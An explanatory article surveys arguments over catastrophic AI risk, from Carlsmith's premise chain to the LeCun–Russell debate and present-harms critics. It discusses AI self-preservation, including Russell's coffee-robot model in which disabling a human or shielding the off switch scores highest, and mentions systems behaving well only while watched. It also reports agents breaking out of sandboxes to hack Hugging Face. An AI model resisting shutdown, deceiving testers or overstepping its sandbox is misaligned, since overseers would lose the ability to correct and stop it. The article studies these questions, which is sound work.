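# How critics and rival developers have received arguments about catastrophic AI risk

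## The claim that AI could cause a catastrophe, and where people reject it

Some developers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and some academics who study it, believe it could cause a catastrophe as severe as human extinction. Other researchers, rival companies, investors and officials reject the claim, deny its urgency or question the motives of those who make it. The worry predates today's chatbots. eNCA's *Doomers and boosters* (2026) recounts that Elon Musk and others backed the founding of OpenAI in 2015 partly because they did not trust Google with the technology. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio led a wave of public warnings. Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with them, has long called such fears overblown. Euronews' *Doomers vs boosters* (2026) contrasts Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic,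 who warns that AI could wipe out humanity, with Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who calls this nonsense.

Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI causes mass death or comparable harm to society, whether through misuse, accident or loss of control. Existential risk is the chance of human extinction, or of a permanent and severe loss of humanity's power over its future. An existential catastrophe could therefore leave everyone alive but unable to decide anything important ever again. A person's estimate of the probability that AI causes such a catastrophe is informally called their p(doom), and opponents call people with high estimates "doomers".

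### The chain of premises

The case for worry is a chain of claims. Most critics accept some of them, so it helps to lay them out:

1. Companies will soon build powerful AI.
2. It will act with some independence.
3. It may be misaligned, or people may misuse it.
4. The harm could be vast.
5. Ordinary correction may come too late.
6. So costly precautions make sense now.

Powerful AI means AI that outperforms top human experts in most fields and can act on its own for long periods. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Frontier developers, or frontier labs, are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, and several of them openly aim to build powerful AI, superintelligence, or both.

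Independence matters because a system that only answers questions leaves the acting to people. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021) describes a dangerous kind of independence, in which a system would make and carry out plans to pursue objectives, and its picture of the world would be accurate enough to include what it would gain from power over people. If the system could also beat the best humans at tasks such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion, it would be what Carlsmith calls an APS system (advanced, planning, strategically aware).

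Alignment, in the third premise, means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Some writers use the word more broadly. The glossary in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, defines it in terms of human values and interests. A system that faithfully helps a terrorist is aligned in the narrow sense, so the premise has to mention misuse separately. In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) divide scenarios in which all or almost all humans die into five types according to who intended the killing: a state, an institution, an individual, the AI itself, or nobody. Only one of the five requires an AI that intends to kill, so a critic who refutes that scenario still has to address the other four.

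Carlsmith's threshold for a "high-impact" failure is a trillion dollars of damage, roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. That would be terrible, but the world has survived larger disasters. Carlsmith cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States alone $16 trillion. Much of the disagreement is about how far a trillion-dollar disaster is from the end of human control.

The fifth premise depends on whether people can correct problems with AI as they arise. With most technologies, accidents lead to recalls, new laws and better engineering. Carlsmith expects the same to happen with AI, at least at first, but he sees several ways this could fail. AI systems might do the research that produces more capable AI systems, with little human work (recursive self-improvement), and capabilities could then grow faster than anyone learns from mistakes. Careful developers might lose ground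 to careless ones, because safety measures cost money and reduce performance. And a misaligned system might behave well for as long as misbehaviour would get it caught. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which restates Carlsmith's premises in simpler terms, lists a related precondition, that some systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. Correcting an open-weight model is harder still, because anyone can download, run and modify its trained parameters, and its developer cannot recall the copies.

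Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their interests. The legal paper *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) usefully separates control from outcome. People might control a very powerful AI that still sometimes behaves in ways hostile to them, or they might lose control of one that happens to treat them well. The feared case combines lost control with deep hostility to human interests. (The paper's use of "loss of control" is therefore a little wider than the definition above.)

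The last premise is about policy. Precautions range from outside testing to an outright halt. Between these is pacing, which means slowing gains in capability so that safety work can keep up. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* makes the precautionary argument that when a danger might be impossible to contain and the stakes are this high, uncertainty about its exact nature is no reason to wait. That is a fair reason to take the danger seriously, but it does not show which precaution to take. Someone who accepts the argument still has to ask whether a given rule would work and what drawbacks it would have.

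### A worked estimate

In April 2021, while working at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funds AI safety research, Carlsmith assigned probabilities to the premises in a narrower version of this chain. His version covers only catastrophes by 2070 from misaligned systems that seek power, so it excludes misuse, and it does not extend to policy. Each probability is conditional on the earlier premises being true, which allows him to multiply them. The first column of figures in the table below is his. The other two are illustrations that change only the probabilities of the third and fifth premises, to values that a sceptic and a pessimist might hold.

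| Premise (by 2070) | Carlsmith's figure | Sceptic | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 3. Aligned ones are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 0.40 | **0.10** | **0.90** |
| 4. Some seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
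| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 0.40 | **0.05** | **0.90** |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Product | about 5% | about 0.16% | about 26% |

In Carlsmith's column, the first four premises multiply to 13.5%, his implied chance of a failure that causes a trillion dollars of damage, and the last two bring that down to 5.1%. He gives reasons on both sides for his 40% on the third premise. Full alignment is hard because developers select systems for good measurable behaviour without directly controlling or understanding the systems' objectives. But strong selection against visible power-seeking during training might help a lot, and ordinary testing should catch many problems unless the system is actively deceiving its testers. On the fifth premise, he stresses that a trillion dollars of damage is far short of disempowering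 everyone, but he also thinks a world that has already let things get that bad is poorly placed to recover.

The sceptic and the pessimist agree on four of the six premises, yet their totals differ by a factor of 162. The sceptic's 0.05 matches a real estimate. Carlsmith (2023) reports in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that a panel of forecasters with strong track records put the fifth premise at 5%. The panel rated the third premise at 58%, higher than Carlsmith had, and arrived at about 1% overall. They thought alignment would probably be hard but that people would cope anyway, so a low total alone does not show which premise someone doubts.

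By May 2022, Carlsmith had raised his estimate of the risk to above 10%. He had called the estimate unstable in the original report. Low and high values for the premises gave him anything from about 1% to about 40%, and his central guess varied between 1% and 10% with his mood. A reader in 2026 who treats the first premise as certain and keeps his other 2021 figures gets 8%.

Critics object to the method from both directions. Some of those more worried than Carlsmith think that long chains of premises make estimates too low. People hesitate to give any one premise a very high probability, so every added premise shrinks the product, and they may also overlook how strongly the premises are correlated. In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, the forecaster Eli Lifland makes a related objection. The report is framed around what must go wrong for catastrophe to happen,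 rather than what must go right for humanity to reach lasting safety, and Lifland thinks this leads to estimates that are too low. Carlsmith tried a version with three premises (65%, 35% and 20%) and again got about 5%, though he admits he was by then used to thinking in terms of the original six. He also notes that his total is a lower bound, because a power-seeking catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises is false.

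In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026) objects to stating any probability at all. Nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI, and no field has a record of predicting one, but the public hears "10%" from a scientist at an AI company as an expert measurement. Carlsmith would concede much of this, and he asks readers to hold the numbers very lightly. But he defends using them because vague phrases such as "significant risk" make it harder to find out where people disagree. Gold's objection seems strongest against a single figure presented on its own. It has less force against a table like the one above, where anyone can replace an entry and see how the result changes.

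### Where each camp breaks the chain

The 2023 essay *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* sorted the people in this dispute by whether far-future dangers, present harms, or business and national security drive them. eNCA divides them into doomers, accelerationists (who want to build as fast as possible) and a cautious middle. McQue (2026), in *The AI safety debate is confusing*, rejects the picture of two opposing sides. Unlike these schemes, sorting people by the premise they reject points to the evidence that ought to change their minds.

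Some critics reject the first premise because they doubt that AI will become capable enough to cause a catastrophe. LeCun has long argued that large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, will not lead to human-level intelligence. One respondent in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, answered, "The current approach does not lead to general AI at all!" New models test this position every few months. Another respondent complained that people wrongly assume the warnings concern language models alone. Someone who doubts today's methods could still accept the rest of the argument for whatever replaces them.

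People who think control is tractable accept that AI could become capable enough but reject the third premise. LeCun is also in this group, because he sees no reason why an intelligent machine would want to dominate anyone. The philosophy paper *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) challenges the same premise. It argues that the leading defences of the claim that capable systems would seek power do not establish a version strong enough to support the conclusion. If that is right, the premise is unproven but could still be true.

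Others expect AI to spread slowly. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who describe AI as a "normal technology", think that institutions take decades to adopt an invention, however fast laboratories develop it. They mainly dispute the fifth premise, because slow adoption leaves time to correct problems by ordinary means. Carlsmith agrees that gradual progress would help, but adds that failures could still keep getting worse if nobody has found an alignment method that keeps up with growing capabilities without unacceptable sacrifices.

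Present-harms critics put discrimination, surveillance, labour and concentrated corporate power ahead of speculative catastrophe. Prominent examples are Timnit Gebru, a former Google researcher, and Meredith Whittaker, who runs the messaging service Signal. They object largely to the sixth premise, arguing that attention and regulation are scarce and should not go to extinction risk. This objection does not require an estimate of p(doom). Some of the surveyed experts gave similar answers. One thought the pressing danger was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways". Another pointed to slow structural damage from false news, inequality and autonomous weapons, which could add up to a catastrophe without a rogue machine.

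Others accept the danger but doubt that a particular rival should be in charge of the technology. Musk had this doubt about Google early on, and Amodei left OpenAI because he felt that the company did not take the technology's potential and dangers seriously enough.

The last camp accepts every step of the argument and thinks that even the companies' own warnings fall short and the precautions on offer are far too small. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist, has argued for two decades that a sufficiently powerful AI would wipe out humanity. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, told Kaste (2025) of the US broadcaster NPR that time to stop a superhuman AI was running out. Some people inside the companies say similar things. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", according to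 Ali (2026). Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic and stayed, agreed with Coxon, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, and said that the company had no plan to solve the problem.

One person can hold several of these positions at once, as LeCun does, and ITPro Today's *Doomsday to Utopia* found the subgroups "fairly fluid" even where they seem to contradict each other. Some people's public statements don't show which position they hold. Huang's verdict of "nonsense", for example, could apply to any of the first five premises.

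### Is the risk real, is the speaker sincere, is the policy good?

Public arguments about AI tend to mix these three questions together, although an answer to one settles very little about the others. Some critics call Amodei a hypocrite because Anthropic releases leading models while warning about them. If they are right, that is a good reason to distrust the company's promises, but it has no bearing on how difficult alignment is. Sincerity also doesn't show that a warning is correct. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic both signed a statement acknowledging a risk of extinction from AI, as Kaste notes in *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh*, and they could have believed it and been wrong.

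Motives matter when a claim rests on the speaker's authority. Accepting Hubinger's 10% as a bare figure means trusting his judgement and his view from inside, so it is fair to question his position and interests. Carlsmith has interests too. He worked for a funder of AI safety research, he warned readers that most of the people he discussed the subject with were already worried about it, and in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) he announced that he was joining Anthropic to help design the character of its model, Claude. But he states his premises openly, so a suspicious reader can reject all six of his numbers and still use the argument.

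People can also object to AI safety rules without denying that AI could cause a catastrophe. In 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen warned that the proposed rules could create a "cartel of government-blessed A.I. vendors", as quoted in Fortune's *The A.I. safety debate isn't just polarized* (2023). This is a charge of regulatory capture, in which rules end up serving the firms they regulate, for example by shutting out competitors. Garry Tan, who runs the start-up incubator Y Combinator, argues that small companies cannot absorb the cost of safety rules. Both men could be right about the rules even if the danger is real. Similarly, someone who fears extinction might still support preemption, in which a US federal law or order overrides state laws on the same subject, because they prefer a single national rule to fifty different ones.

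The reaction to the 2023 open letter, which called for a six-month pause in developing the most advanced AI systems, shows how three questions get confused: whether there was a danger, whether the pause would have made anyone safer, and why its supporters wanted it. Musk signed the letter, and some critics suggested that the pause was meant to let his own planned AI laboratory catch up. They may have been right about his motives, but that would not settle the other two questions.

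## 2014 to 2019: researchers argue over whether machines would seek power

In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, brought the case for worrying about AI to a wide audience with his book *Superintelligence*. He compared humans facing machines that might rapidly outgrow their intelligence to "small children playing with a bomb". BioEdge, a bioethics news site, called the book a bestseller endorsed by Elon Musk and Bill Gates. Musk tweeted that August that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and in October he told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that building it was like "summoning the demon".

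Many people who built AI thought it was silly to worry that machines would seek power. In Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015), Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, complained that the popular fear "equates intelligence with autonomy". He told GeekWire in 2016 that the idea of an AI takeover "just has no foundation", since AI systems had only ever done very narrow tasks. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, said in 2015 that worrying about killer robots was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. His comparison now looks wrong about timing, because AI systems can already prove mathematical theorems while nobody has settled Mars.

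In July 2017 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, called doomsday talk "pretty irresponsible", arguing that slowing AI down would delay safer cars and better medical diagnosis. Elon Musk replied that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was "limited". Neither man engaged much with the other's argument, and neither was neutral, since Facebook depended heavily on AI and Musk had helped found OpenAI.

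Two advocates of safety research had answered the point about timing before Ng made it, in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014). They expected human-level machine intelligence later than AI scientists tended to, but wanted to start early because they thought the necessary research and coordination would take several decades, as with climate change. They feared that a machine would wipe people out as a side effect of pursuing something else, not that it would "wake up" and want them dead.

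### The 2016 poll of AI researchers

In March 2016 Etzioni tried to settle what experts thought with an anonymous survey, which the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sent on his behalf to 193 of its Fellows, people with long and significant records in the field. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives the details. The only question gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and then asked, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?"

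In 2016, Oren Etzioni surveyed Fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence about when superintelligence would be achieved. Eighty Fellows, 41% of those surveyed, responded. None chose "in the next 10 years", 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose never. Etzioni published the results under the headline "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity".

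In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, published in MIT Technology Review, Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, objected mainly that the poll had not asked about threats. Two Fellows who expected superintelligence in 40 years would have given the same answer even if one thought it would probably kill everyone and the other looked forward to it. Etzioni drew conclusions about danger from the predicted dates by treating anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon". Russell had himself answered "more than 25 years", and was annoyed that his answer was presented as evidence that he wasn't worried. He and Dafoe pointed out that the same data would support the headline that 75% of experts think superintelligence is inevitable.

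They added that Bostrom had asked about harm when he surveyed the 100 most cited AI researchers. More than half of those who replied gave at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out "on balance bad" or "extremely bad". That isn't strong evidence either, because only 29 of the 100 replied and "on balance bad" covers many outcomes well short of catastrophe.

In his published response, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous Fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. He maintained that claims about risk should rest on data, but he did not address the objection that his data were about something else. The Fellows' answers to the question he did ask have held up so far, since the first ten years ended in March 2026 without a system that meets Bostrom's definition.

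### The coffee robot

Polls cannot show whether the argument for danger is sound. Its core is a claim called instrumental convergence, which Bostrom popularised and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro had set out earlier. It goes roughly like this:

1. A capable system pursues some final goal, such as making money or curing a disease.
2. It can work out which intermediate steps would help.
3. Some steps help with almost any final goal. A system that someone has switched off achieves nothing, and money, computing power and influence are useful for nearly everything.
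4. So systems with very different goals would all have reasons to avoid shutdown and gain resources.
5. People who want to switch the system off, or who need the same resources, are then in its way.

A system could resist being shut down without hatred, consciousness or a survival instinct, but it would have to be capable enough to understand that it has an off switch and to interfere with it. Some systems would have no reason to resist, such as one whose goal is to shut itself down.

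In a 2017 interview with Vanity Fair, Russell gave his version of the argument, in which a robot whose job is to fetch coffee has a reason to stay in existence because it "can't fetch the coffee if it's dead". He later restated the point as a toy Markov decision process, a mathematical model of an agent that chooses actions and collects rewards. Suppose that delivering the coffee earns 1 point, nothing else affects the score, and there is a probability *p* that a human switches the robot off first. If the robot leaves the human alone, its expected score is 1 − *p*. If it can press a button that disables the human, without losing points, its expected score is 1. Pressing the button is therefore the best choice whenever *p* is above zero.

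As mathematics, this is airtight. The dispute is about whether any real machine would resemble the model.

### "Don't Fear the Terminator"

In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American in September 2019, Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that intelligence is only a means to an end and "does not generate the drive for domination, any more than horns do". People assume that an intelligent machine would want to dominate, they argued, because intelligence helped our primate ancestors gain status and reproduce. AI systems never went through natural selection, so they have no survival instinct unless somebody builds one in. LeCun and Zador also noted that female Asian elephants are highly intelligent but live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, and that orangutans live mostly alone. They suggested that the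 urge to dominate has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. They expected AI to cause real trouble in war, employment and inequality, and thought talk of a takeover distracted from it.

This is a good answer to the films, but it doesn't apply to Russell's coffee robot, which has no urge to dominate anyone. LeCun and Zador wrote that intelligence can serve whatever goals people set for it, and Russell's argument starts from that premise.

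Commenters noticed this as soon as LeCun posted the essay on Facebook. The transcript, *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, begins with a reader named Elliot Olds, who remarked that he had never seen LeCun address the point directly. An AI with the goal of making as much money as possible in the stock market, Olds wrote, would resist shutdown because shutdown ends the earning. Russell then posted his toy model, and Yoshua Bengio asked LeCun what he made of it. LeCun had five replies:

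1. Once the coffee has arrived, the robot has no further reason to protect itself, and its owner can turn it off.
2. Only someone "unbelievably stupid" would give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective with no safeguards in it.
3. Competent designers would include a way to add new terms to the objective later, much as education and laws shape people.
4. Physics limits even the most intelligent machine, and people could attack its hardware.
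5. A second machine, built only to neutralise the first, would win if it had similar computing resources, because specialised machines always beat general ones.

LeCun's case depends mainly on the safeguards. His point about the delivered coffee is right for a single cup, but Olds's stock trader has a task that never ends. The defensive machine would also need to be under control, and the rule that specialised machines beat general ones looks much weaker now that general-purpose models have displaced specialised ones in much language and software work.

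Zador disputed the toy model's assumption that disabling the human was the robot's best option. Outside the model, he argued, people would retaliate or build protector robots. If the robot were powerful enough not to fear retaliation, he said, it could put a forcefield around its off switch and leave everyone alive. Russell answered that he had defined the problem so that disabling the human was optimal, and that Zador had changed the problem. He added that a robot nobody can ever switch off was also one of the things he was trying to avoid.

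The table below uses invented numbers to illustrate what each side had right. The chance of a switch-off is 1%, the retaliation Zador described has a 5% chance of stopping the coffee, and LeCun's safeguard deducts 10 points for disabling a person.

| What the robot does | Russell's model | With retaliation | With a safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the human alone | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Disables the human | 1.00 | 0.95 | −9.00 |
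| Shields its off switch | not available | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Zador and LeCun both make violence a bad choice for the machine. In both of their columns, though, shielding the switch now scores highest, so people still cannot stop the machine. The designers can penalise shielding too, but then they have to anticipate the next tactic, such as talking the owner out of pressing the switch.

LeCun compared the worry to saying that cars without brakes would kill people. He agreed that they would, but asked why anyone would leave out the brakes. Francesca Rossi, an AI researcher at IBM, agreed that designers would teach a robot that coffee isn't worth a life, though she called this a research challenge. Richard Mallah, who worked on AI safety, replied that there are too many such caveats to list, and that people have strong commercial reasons to release a system before getting it right.

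Russell said that people build machines with the wrong objectives "all the time", and gave the example of social media systems that maximise clicks. LeCun responded that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell thought this proved his point, because Facebook's designers were not stupid and had still given the wrong objective to a system that reached billions of people. LeCun thought it showed that engineers fix side effects after they appear, as happens with every technology.

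The example partly supports both of them, because clever people did choose a bad objective for Facebook's ranking system and did manage to change it. But that system had no way to resist its engineers, and the power-seeking argument is about systems that might. Near the end, LeCun narrowed the disagreement to almost exactly this point. He suggested that both sides accepted that nobody can foresee every effect of an objective, and that people must therefore be able to update it. In his account, they disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a powerful system whose objective nobody could modify.

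Bengio, who acted as a kind of referee, suspected that the disagreement was partly about tolerance for risk. LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell would not accept the remaining 0.1% when the stakes were existential. Bengio also warned that one greedy or foolish person could release a dangerous system however good the available safeguards were, a danger that had hardly come up. He wrote that as systems become more powerful, each mistake does more damage and leaves less time to react. In 2019 he still thought such machines were not coming soon.

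LeCun's best point came late in the thread and got less attention than it deserved. He argued that AI systems of the time did not pursue objectives once they were in use, because engineers trained them in advance and they then carried out what they had learned. Russell's model shows what an ideal optimiser would do, but a trained system may be nothing like one. Finding out whether it is takes evidence about how trained systems behave, and in 2019 there was very little. LeCun wrote that until someone had at least the beginnings of a design for an autonomous machine, "we are arguing about the sex of angels". The Next Web put that line at the top of its report, *Why Facebook’s AI guru isn’t scared of killer robots* (2019).

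### LeCun's position up to 2026

Bengio led public warnings in 2023. LeCun's view has barely changed, and *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* lists his estimate of the probability of catastrophe as effectively zero. In late 2025 he announced that he was leaving Meta to start Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs. Smith (2025) reported that within a month LeCun was seeking funds at a valuation of about $3.5 billion. AMI Labs builds "world models", systems that predict how actions will change the physical world and can use those predictions to plan.

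The company is a bet that the rest of the industry has chosen the wrong method. In an April talk that Brown University (2026) wrote up, LeCun called the idea that large language models will reach human-level intelligence "complete BS", and by then AMI had raised over $1 billion. Asked the same question by Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*, he answered, "Absolutely no." (Gamble's investment fund has a stake in AMI.)

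LeCun supports this with arithmetic reported in IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), a Chinese article on a recent interview. A large model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, which are roughly words. At three bytes each, they total 60 to 90 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about 2 megabytes per second, so the child has taken in about 115 terabytes of visual data. LeCun rounds both totals to 100 terabytes and concludes that training on text alone can never produce human-level intelligence.

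The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow. Most of what a child sees in one second closely resembles what they saw the second before, so raw bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn. Children born blind still develop human-level intelligence. An argument about text applies only weakly to models that also learn from images and video.

*Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI’s shift to physical world* (Jo, 2026) reports that at an event in Seoul in October 2026, LeCun granted that AI proves theorems and passes professional exams. His remaining objection was that robots still struggle with chores that a ten-year-old can do without training. That gap is real, and it may well mean that language models are missing something important. But an AI doesn't need to do chores to break into computer systems or manipulate people, so the gap offers little reassurance about those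 dangers.

At the same event, LeCun called an AI takeover science fiction and said that today's AI only replays accumulated human knowledge, except in mathematics and software (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). AI research consists mostly of mathematics and software, so his exception covers the skills that matter most for recursive self-improvement. He still expects progress to come gradually, across many fields, with no sudden arrival of a superhuman system.

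His plan for safety has also become more specific. In February 2026 Bengio proposed, at a summit in Delhi, that AI systems should make predictions without having any goals, since goals might give them dangerous drives. LeCun recommended the exact opposite in a post that *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026) reproduces. He called language models "intrinsically unsafe" because they have no objectives and merely imitate the people who wrote their training text. He wants "objective-driven" systems, which by construction can do nothing except fulfil the goals people give them, within guardrails that they cannot break. (In Seoul he was more relaxed about language models, and said that developers can fine-tune them not to give dangerous answers.)

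This makes Russell's argument more relevant to LeCun's machines than to the ones LeCun criticises. A planner with a fixed goal and an accurate model of the world, including its own off switch, matches Russell's example of the coffee robot. LeCun's guardrails would be stronger than the safeguard in the table, because a hard constraint removes an option entirely, while a penalty only lowers its score. But somebody still has to write constraints that stop the machine from shielding the switch or manipulating its owner, and the system has to predict correctly which actions would break them. Nobody has tested this on a machine capable enough for the argument to matter.

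In October 2026 LeCun told Forlini that he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity (*AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, 2026). The phrase "zero concerns", which the headline applies to extinction, was about several incidents in which AI agents had gone out of bounds, including one in July when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LeCun blamed the sandboxes, the sealed environments that should have contained the agents, which he called "leaky and horribly designed". He said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do".

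Russell could say the same of the coffee robot. The incidents also weaken the 2019 claim that there is no design for an autonomous machine, since these agents acted in the real world without anyone directing each step. LeCun now says that many leading AI labs lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity, which fits badly with his earlier argument that anyone clever enough to build a superintelligent machine would be clever enough to include safeguards. He can still reply that today's systems are too weak for such incompetence to be catastrophic, and in Seoul he did say that current AI isn't smart enough to control humanity, but this could stop being true as AI becomes more capable.

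## 2020 to 2023: the objection that extinction talk hides present harms

In 2019 LeCun and Zador mentioned, almost in passing, that talk of a robot takeover distracted people from real problems. Over the next four years this became the main objection of researchers who study how AI already affects people, some of whom had worked at AI companies.

Timnit Gebru, the best known of these critics, co-led Google's ethical AI team and had co-written research showing that facial recognition was less accurate for women and people of colour. On 2 December 2020 she announced on Twitter that Google had forced her out, after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) gives both accounts. Jeff Dean, the head of Google AI, told colleagues that the paper "didn't meet our bar for publication", partly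 because it left out recent work on making models less biased and more energy-efficient. He said that Gebru had offered to resign unless Google met certain conditions. Gebru said that she had asked to negotiate a leaving date after her holiday, and that Google cut off her email before she got back. According to Fortune (2020), she said the company had fired her over a message accusing it of claiming to support diversity without acting on it.

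The draft cited 128 works. A Google researcher in Montreal said the company had only ever checked his own papers for sensitive material, never for the quality of the literature review. More than 1,400 Google employees signed a letter of protest. Whichever side ended the job, these critics understandably distrust companies that supervise research into their own products.

### "Stochastic Parrots"

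Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) published the paper the following March as *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. Emily Bender is a computational linguist at the University of Washington. Margaret Mitchell, who had also overseen ethical AI research at Google, was credited as "Shmargaret Shmitchell". The paper describes drawbacks of making language models ever larger, but does not include extinction among them.

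Bender and colleagues first raised environmental harm, citing an estimate that one training procedure had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, about what the average person causes in 57 years. That procedure included an unusually energy-intensive search for the best design, and training one ordinary model of the time took roughly as much energy as a flight across America. They were more concerned about who would bear the harm. The Maldives may be under water by 2100, they wrote, and nobody builds comparable models for Dhivehi, the language spoken there.

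"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also objected to the training data. Internet text overrepresents young people and people from rich countries, and in English it overrepresents white supremacist and misogynistic views. When a data set is too big to document, nobody can work out what is wrong with it, so the paper recommended collecting only as much text as developers can document.

Their third complaint was that the field was wasting its effort. Language models learn from the form of language without access to its meaning, so high scores on tests of understanding might lead researchers "down the garden path". The paper calls such a model a "stochastic parrot" because it strings pieces of language together according to how they usually combine, "without any reference to meaning". People instinctively look for a speaker behind fluent text and trust it too much. In the paper's most vivid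 example, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook translated his "good morning" into Hebrew as "attack them".

The warnings about bias and energy use in "Stochastic Parrots" have held up better than its claim that language models haphazardly stitch phrases together. Language models now prove theorems, which is hard to do that way. Bender could reply that the claim was about whether models understand meaning, however well they perform. But that question has little bearing on catastrophic risk, which depends on what a system can do. Facebook's translator didn't need to understand Arabic to get a man arrested, and a system that broke into a power grid wouldn't need to understand electricity in Bender's sense.

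### The reply to the pause letter

The March 2023 pause letter cited the Stochastic Parrots paper in its support. Three days later, the paper's four listed authors criticized the letter in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (Gebru, Bender and colleagues, 2023). They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks on AI-generated media, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They objected that the letter addressed none of the harms already under way: companies were exploiting workers and taking other people's data, synthetic media was spreading rapidly, and a few people were accumulating too much power.

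These critics wanted laws that make companies disclose their training data and model designs and hold them accountable for their products' output. They also wanted the people affected to have a say, such as gig workers, artists and the workers who develop post-traumatic stress from filtering chatbots' output. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell called ignoring active harms "a privilege that some of us don't have". *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) records the blunter objection that elites worry about extinction because it is the one AI harm likely to reach them.

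This statement and Gebru's later work with the philosopher Émile Torres combine four claims:

1. The extinction scenarios are unfounded.
2. Talking about them takes attention, money and law away from people whom AI harms now.
3. The talk flatters the companies by making their products sound almost all-powerful.
4. It comes from an ideology with objectionable roots.

Someone could accept any one of these and reject the rest.

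### Are the scenarios unfounded?

Gebru and colleagues called powerful digital minds "imaginary" but did not argue the point at length. To establish it, a critic has to refute a step in the argument for catastrophic risk. El Louadi's *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) at least challenges that argument, which runs from an intelligence explosion through superintelligence to lethal misalignment. The harm AI does today, however serious, isn't evidence for or against worse harm later.

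In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". The best reply is in *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 response to the editorial, which argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. This is a reason to consider extinction, but not to rank it above harms that are certain. That ranking depends on how probable extinction is, and *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* notes that doubts about an AI catastrophe make other causes relatively more attractive, including poverty, climate change and AI's immediate harms.

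### Testing the claim about attention

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct the distraction argument step by step. Extinction talk supposedly increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy debates while they call for self-regulation, lets companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for the future. Present harms then go unaddressed. Swoboda and colleagues find most of this largely unsupported. (Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter.)

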